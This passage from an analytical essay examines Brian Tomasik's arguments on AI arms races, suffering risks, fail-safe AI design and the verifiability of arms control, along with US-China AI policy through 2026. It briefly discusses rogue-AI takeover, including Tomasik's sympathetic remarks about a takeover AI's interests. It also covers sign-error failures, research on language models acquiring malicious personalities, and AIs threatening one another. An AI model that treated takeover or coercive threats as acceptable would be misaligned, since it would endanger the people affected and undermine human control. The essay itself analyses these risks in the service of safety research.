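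Tomasik took a firmer view on space colonization. In the 2011 essay, he estimated about a 70% chance that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving aside any compromises they make with people who want to reduce suffering. His main reason is that life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of the energy from stars. A civilization that captured much more could run vastly more minds, and even a low rate of suffering among them would produce a large total.

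One possible reply is that humans might be kinder than aliens who would otherwise colonize the same region. Tomasik tests this reply by supposing that human values would cause half as much suffering as alien values, but that humans have a 50% chance of losing control of colonization. Human expansion would then reduce suffering only if aliens were more than 75% likely to colonize the region if humans did not.

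Taken alone, the 70% estimate is a reason against anything that helps humanity reach space, which could include preventing a war. But it is not a reason to prefer a rogue AI, because an AI with almost any ambitious goal would probably also colonize space to get resources.

Tomasik found the case for caution clearer if the first advanced AIs were emulations of human brains. They would have roughly human goals and would usually want to expand into space, so an accident would be unlikely to be harmless. He thought a race to build them would probably cause more suffering than a slower, more deliberate transition.

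A rogue AI might also have interests, which is why Tomasik remarks in the arms-race essay that a hastily built AI might benefit even if human nations lost. In the longer essay, he argues that it would be chauvinistic to dismiss a mind more capable than ours because its design is unfamiliar. He compares humans killed by such an AI to ants crushed during the construction of an art gallery. Still, he does not conclude that a takeover would be good, because the AI might achieve its goals without caring about the suffering of the countless lesser minds it used along the way.

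### Near misses and fail-safe measures

Safety work could also make a failure worse. An AI that maximizes paperclips has no goals specifically about creatures that can suffer, but an AI with almost the right goals would, and it might get something badly wrong. Tomasik discusses these near misses in a later essay on his site Reducing Suffering. In the extreme case, an error reverses the sign of the AI's goals, so it minimizes everything people value. In a milder case, an AI told to fill space with happy minds creates minds with severe mental illness.

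A harmless version of the sign error has already occurred. The *Beginner's guide* recounts that OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce such text instead. Tomasik also shows why even a small chance of a sign error could matter. If the future would by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, and a sign error would produce that maximum, then a risk above one in a million could outweigh all the benefits of giving an AI concern about suffering.

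Tomasik describes the risk of a near miss as a curve. The risk is close to zero with no alignment research, because nobody is aiming at human values. It rises to a peak with some research, then falls to zero with perfect research. Nobody knows which side of the peak we are on. If we have not reached it, slowing a race to allow more safety work could raise this particular risk. If we have passed it, racing would be the danger, because a team that skipped its final checks could turn a success into a near miss.

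The risk of near misses weakens the inference from safer AI to less suffering but doesn't reverse it. Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall than other failures. An AI with roughly human values might at least avoid simulating torture, while a paperclip maximizer would have no such constraint. The AI with roughly human values might also misunderstand what makes a mind conscious and so create fewer minds able to suffer.

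Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, proposes "fail-safe" measures, which would limit the suffering an AI caused if its makers lost control. Researchers could work first on the errors with the worst consequences, or give an AI a simpler backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety test. They could also concentrate on designs whose failures would be especially bad. An AI whose only goal was to protect one paperclip, for example, would have resources to spare for simulations and other precautions that might involve suffering, whereas a paperclip maximizer would need those resources to make paperclips.

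Gloor argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than producing an ideal one, which requires many things to go right together. The difficulty is persuading developers to adopt measures that prevent the worst outcomes. He expects careful developers to be receptive, but thinks a project that takes no safety precautions would be harder to persuade. A team that cuts ordinary safety work to win a race is unlikely to spend time on a backup goal. People concerned about suffering therefore have a better reason to oppose racing than a general appeal to safety, because a slower project would have time for the particular work they want.

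Tomasik scored possible projects for people who share his aims, giving 10 out of 10 to both suffering-focused safety work and research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI causes more suffering. He gave 4 to general work on AI control and 2 to promoting cooperation on an AI's values, partly because millions of people were already working on the political problems involved. He still wanted to avoid an arms race, which he thought might multiply funding for unsafe AGI research by 10 or even 100.

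### Why cooperate anyway

Tomasik thinks colonizing space will probably increase suffering, but in the 2011 essay he argues that people who want to prevent suffering should not oppose it. He thinks somebody will go ahead regardless, and that those who do will end up with most of the power. Opponents would have a tiny chance of stopping them. People who cooperate have a better chance of winning concessions, such as limits on painful simulations. They also benefit if expansion reduces suffering, which he gives a 30% chance.

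Tomasik adds that people with different values interact repeatedly, so a reputation for cooperation is useful. He recommends starting with cooperation and withdrawing it temporarily if the other side gives nothing back. Hostility could also make "suffering reducers" a despised group, much as violent activists have damaged the animal movement's reputation. He thinks cooperation is arguably the only option that does more good than harm.

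These are good reasons to bargain with people who want to colonize space, but they concern cooperation between people with different moral views, not treaties between countries such as the United States and China. Tomasik connects the two by suggesting that promoting peace is a favour to nearly everyone. Whether that favour reduces suffering depends on what its recipients do in return, and he offers no evidence that governments or AI developers would reciprocate.

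### Suffering-focused work in 2025 and 2026

Later authors have shared Tomasik's doubts about alignment. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that many value systems share an interest in preventing them. The *Beginner's guide* nevertheless says that AI alignment is unlikely to be a robust way to reduce s-risks, since it could increase near misses or give cruel people control of a powerful technology. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (July 2026), Leighton and Veldran warned that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in its moral failings. S-risks remain marginal in wider discussions of AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a broad survey, covers them in an optional note.

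The Center on Long-Term Risk still prioritises preventing suffering and, on its *About us* page, promises a "strong focus on cooperation". But its research has moved from relations between states to the behaviour of AI systems. One of the two main lines of work described in its annual review (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025) is on how language models acquire malicious personalities, including cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious more generally. By its *Summer Update 2026*, the center had decided to narrow this work to malevolent personalities.

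The other line of research concerns "safe Pareto improvements", ways for AIs to bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. For example, developers might give an AI a substitute goal so that a rival directs its threats at something harmless. The center published a research agenda on these methods in April 2026. It is also studying when its own interventions might backfire, a possibility Tomasik represented with a single factor of 0.3.

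This work suggests a link between arms races and suffering that Tomasik's winner-takes-all essay leaves out. If rivals each build a powerful AI, the AIs might threaten or fight one another, and could cause suffering as a tactic even if none wanted it for its own sake. The *Beginner's guide* warns that AIs trained separately may have incompatible ideas of a fair bargain or be unable to see enough of each other's reasoning, and recommends that laboratories coordinate to reduce the danger. The argument applies to AIs that obey their makers as well as to rogue ones, so it doesn't depend on the question that Tomasik could not settle. But it requires at least two AIs powerful enough to fight, and would be much weaker if the first one could take over the world.

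## What arms control and events since 2013 show

Promoting cooperation between states makes sense only if states can hold back from a technology they badly want. Tomasik was not confident they could, and both writers he quotes on whether arms control works were pessimistic.

### Can agreements restrain technology?

The most discouraging evidence in the Center on Long-Term Risk's version of the essay comes from the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms-control agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted at the time and was able to build. He found one possible exception among Soviet programs, the SALT II treaty's limits on missiles with multiple warheads. A year later he thought the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was arguably more significant, though it still only ruled out one use of existing technology.

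Few treaties could pass Greenwood's test. Governments usually won't sign a ban on a weapon they want, so existing bans tend to cover weapons their members could do without. Tomasik counts the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes, but they mostly fit this pattern. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty against them. The Soviet Union signed that treaty, which has no inspectors, but secretly built a very large biological weapons program. The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013, but the treaty's investigators later blamed its air force for further chemical attacks.

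The INF Treaty is a better counterexample to Greenwood than any of these. For three decades it kept the United States from fielding a whole class of land-based missiles. The United States accused Russia of cheating, left the treaty in August 2019 and tested such a missile within three weeks, so the treaty had evidently been holding back a weapon the country could build. But the restraint ended almost as soon as one party wanted to leave.

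The legal scholar John McGinnis, a pessimist like Greenwood, thought international institutions could not verify a ban on AI-driven weapons. Tomasik partly agreed. Like Shulman and Armstrong, he thought limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. A commenter in the LessWrong thread warned that surveillance might have to catch "a few programmers in a few rooms running code". Tomasik mentioned Shulman's suggestion of lie detection but was unsure that governments would accept it.

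AI development no longer looks like the work of a few programmers in a few rooms. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat frontier development as something that takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and inspectors have some hope of finding those chips. They give inspectors two tasks, checking that declared computing is what its owner claims and checking that nobody is doing undeclared computing.

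Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These last three could start fairly soon, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. Violators will probably be able to evade the hardware methods until research has gone much further. The ideas for interviews again include lie detection, with a warning about abuse.

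In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers could spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
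| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The last row largely supports McGinnis, because he was writing about weapons. Tomasik was worried about a race to build AGI, which today would mostly happen in data centers, where the outlook is better.

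The tools that an AI treaty would need most, including on-chip meters and proof of what a training run did, are still at the research stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for recording a data center's traffic, but gives only a schematic design. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a team of Chinese and Western researchers also found that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

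Better instruments may not be enough to produce agreement on verification. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' estimates. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

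Inspections can also reveal secrets, and this problem is worse for AI because civilian and military systems are often the same. For this reason, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in the Perry World House collection. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI.

Daley considers a more modest deal, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but don't limit them. This deal would appeal to countries that don't expect any lead to last. A country that thinks a lead will bring permanent dominance would lose by joining, and Tomasik's essay describes that kind of race.

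States also have less reason to give up advanced AI than missiles, because giving up missiles saves money, while giving up advanced AI means losing new medicines and economic growth. Goldstein and Salib (2025) therefore suggest in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the United States and China merge top laboratories, share the resulting models and split the computing power needed to run them. But the joint laboratory would remove the race only if it remained the best in the world. Each country would still have the problem of verifying that the other wasn't secretly running a better one.

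### Did governments build it first?

Tomasik thought there was a "decent chance" that governments would build AGI first. As of December 2026, private companies lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download.

The US government buys from its AI companies and decides which foreigners they may sell to. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. For comparison, Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts that the government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. By September,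 according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), it was planning to allow some chip sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

The US government has been much less willing to direct what US companies build. The 2025 AI Action Plan called for fewer regulatory barriers and faster government purchasing. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physics.

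China's government does not seem to be running an AGI project either. Its AI+ Initiative, the main national plan, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" for AGI. Transformer also found no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a serious state project would need. Several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals.

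None of this refutes Tomasik's forecast, which was about eventual control, gave no date, and allowed for partnership. Pentagon contracts arguably already count as partnership. The AI Now Institute (2025) described a growing tendency in Washington to treat AI companies as strategic national assets, which is a step in the direction Tomasik expected.

Tomasik's expectation that a military would confiscate private research once it saw the threat has been partly tested. By the last years of the Biden administration, influential officials believed that AGI might be close and that whoever built it first could gain lasting dominance. They restricted China's access to chips but left the American laboratories in private hands. They might have acted differently if AGI had been a few months away, but the episode suggests that a government can take the danger seriously and still prefer helping its companies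 to seizing them.

### Has competition weakened safety?

Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' behavior into account. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic included a similar clause in its October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, reasoning that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. The clauses follow the logic of the 2013 race model, in which a team's best level of safety depends on what the others do. They show that companies expect competitive pressure on safety, but they are weaker evidence of that pressure than a case in which a company actually dropped a safeguard.

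Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies missed commitments to invest in safety, suppressed whistleblowers and rushed products to market. Brundage thinks the corner-cutting he warns about is already visible in the commercial sector. It is hard to say how much of this comes from racing, since a company without rivals might also neglect safety to save money.

The link is clearer in politics, where people openly cite the race as a reason for fewer rules. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that Senator Ted Cruz made a similar argument against European-style regulation in 2025. According to Baker and colleagues, China's government also retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was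 the greatest threat to security. The people who made these arguments may have opposed the rules for other reasons, but they evidently thought the arguments would work.

Much of this competition is between American companies, and treaties would do little about it directly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who argues that the actual AGI race is mostly among US firms. This is closer to Tomasik's "Wild West" than to a contest between two governments, which he thought would be easier to manage.

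Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. Tomasik remarks that competition prevails in most markets "partly by social design", because antitrust law forbids companies from colluding at their customers' expense. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

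Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. The lawsuit is only an allegation, but it lends some support to Tomasik's preference for governments. He did not mention that antitrust law might prevent two companies from agreeing to slow down, whereas two states may lawfully do so.

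The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have started talking about AI. Concern about catastrophic risk had put it at the top of the agenda before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and to a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The channel could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't slow AI development. Both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry for a slowdown, according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

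Wider agreements have so far required little of their signers, and states have mostly tried the least demanding of the remedies Tomasik listed. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

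### Did talk of a race help start one?

A friend warned Tomasik that publicizing the idea of an AI arms race might cause one. If governments took the prospect seriously, they might start racing sooner, leaving less time for AI safety work. This concern differs from the information hazard in the 2013 model, which came from teams learning each other's capabilities.

Tomasik gave the worry some weight by quoting Chalmers's account of a discussion at West Point, where his listeners feared a foreign AI more than AI itself. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people understood how quickly AI could improve itself. His listeners had arrived at the reasoning behind such a race while discussing the dangers of AI, which is roughly what the friend feared.

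One LessWrong reader asked whether Tomasik had just published an idea while leaving open whether anyone should discuss it in public. Tomasik replied that he had first consulted people in two private conversations, and the consensus favored posting on LessWrong. He wanted the same care before anyone took the idea to governments. He also had in mind the "unilateralist's curse," in which any one of many people can release something, so the person most optimistic about releasing it decides for everyone. He suggested that if open discussion proved too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation without giving this reason for it.

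Tomasik's gut feeling was that speaking openly about an AI arms race was "not too risky". He reasoned that popular films had already made powerful AI familiar, and that governments could not design inspections for a technology they did not understand. He had also never heard anyone else complain that analysts talked too much about arms races. He thought a concrete danger would do more to persuade people to cooperate than a general appeal to harmony. His most important reason was that governments that considered the problem decades in advance would have time to negotiate and would be less likely to panic.

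Events since 2013 have weakened this last argument. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was already warning that both a race and the rhetoric of one could encourage corner-cutting and conflict. American officials became preoccupied with AGI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when many of them thought AGI might be imminent. Governments may therefore have had only a few years to think, rather than the decades Tomasik hoped for.

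Transformer traces how the idea of a race with China spread in Washington, drawing on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Much of it came from people who were selling something or wanted to avoid regulation. In 2017 Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technology such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors.

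People concerned about AI risk also played a part, which is closer to what the friend warned about. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, as one of the people behind the Biden administration's chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused partly on global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that helped shape the administration's views. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. The Cairo Review says Bostrom had raised the idea that the first AI could give a decisive advantage long before officials applied it to China. Neither account suggests that Tomasik's essay influenced the people involved.

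It is much harder to show that the talk of a race caused anything. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and ChatGPT would have alarmed governments whatever anyone had written about races. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves say that the rhetoric partly reflected real shifts in strategy. The people who know best what moved officials are often the ones who lobbied them, and they may exaggerate or play down their own role. And nobody can observe how Washington would have responded to the same news from China and Silicon Valley if officials hadn't heard it described as a race.

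Researchers also disagree about how much of a race there is. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US–China contest for global dominance largely a fiction, arguing that a race needs two competitors trying to win and that China has shown limited interest in AGI. He worries that people's belief in the story could make it true. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge University anthology share that fear.

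The best test would be whether American talk changed Chinese behavior, and the evidence so far is thin. One Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The chip controls may have mattered more than any speech, because they gave Huawei and its suppliers a reason to build up a Chinese chip industry whether or not anyone in Beijing believed in AGI.
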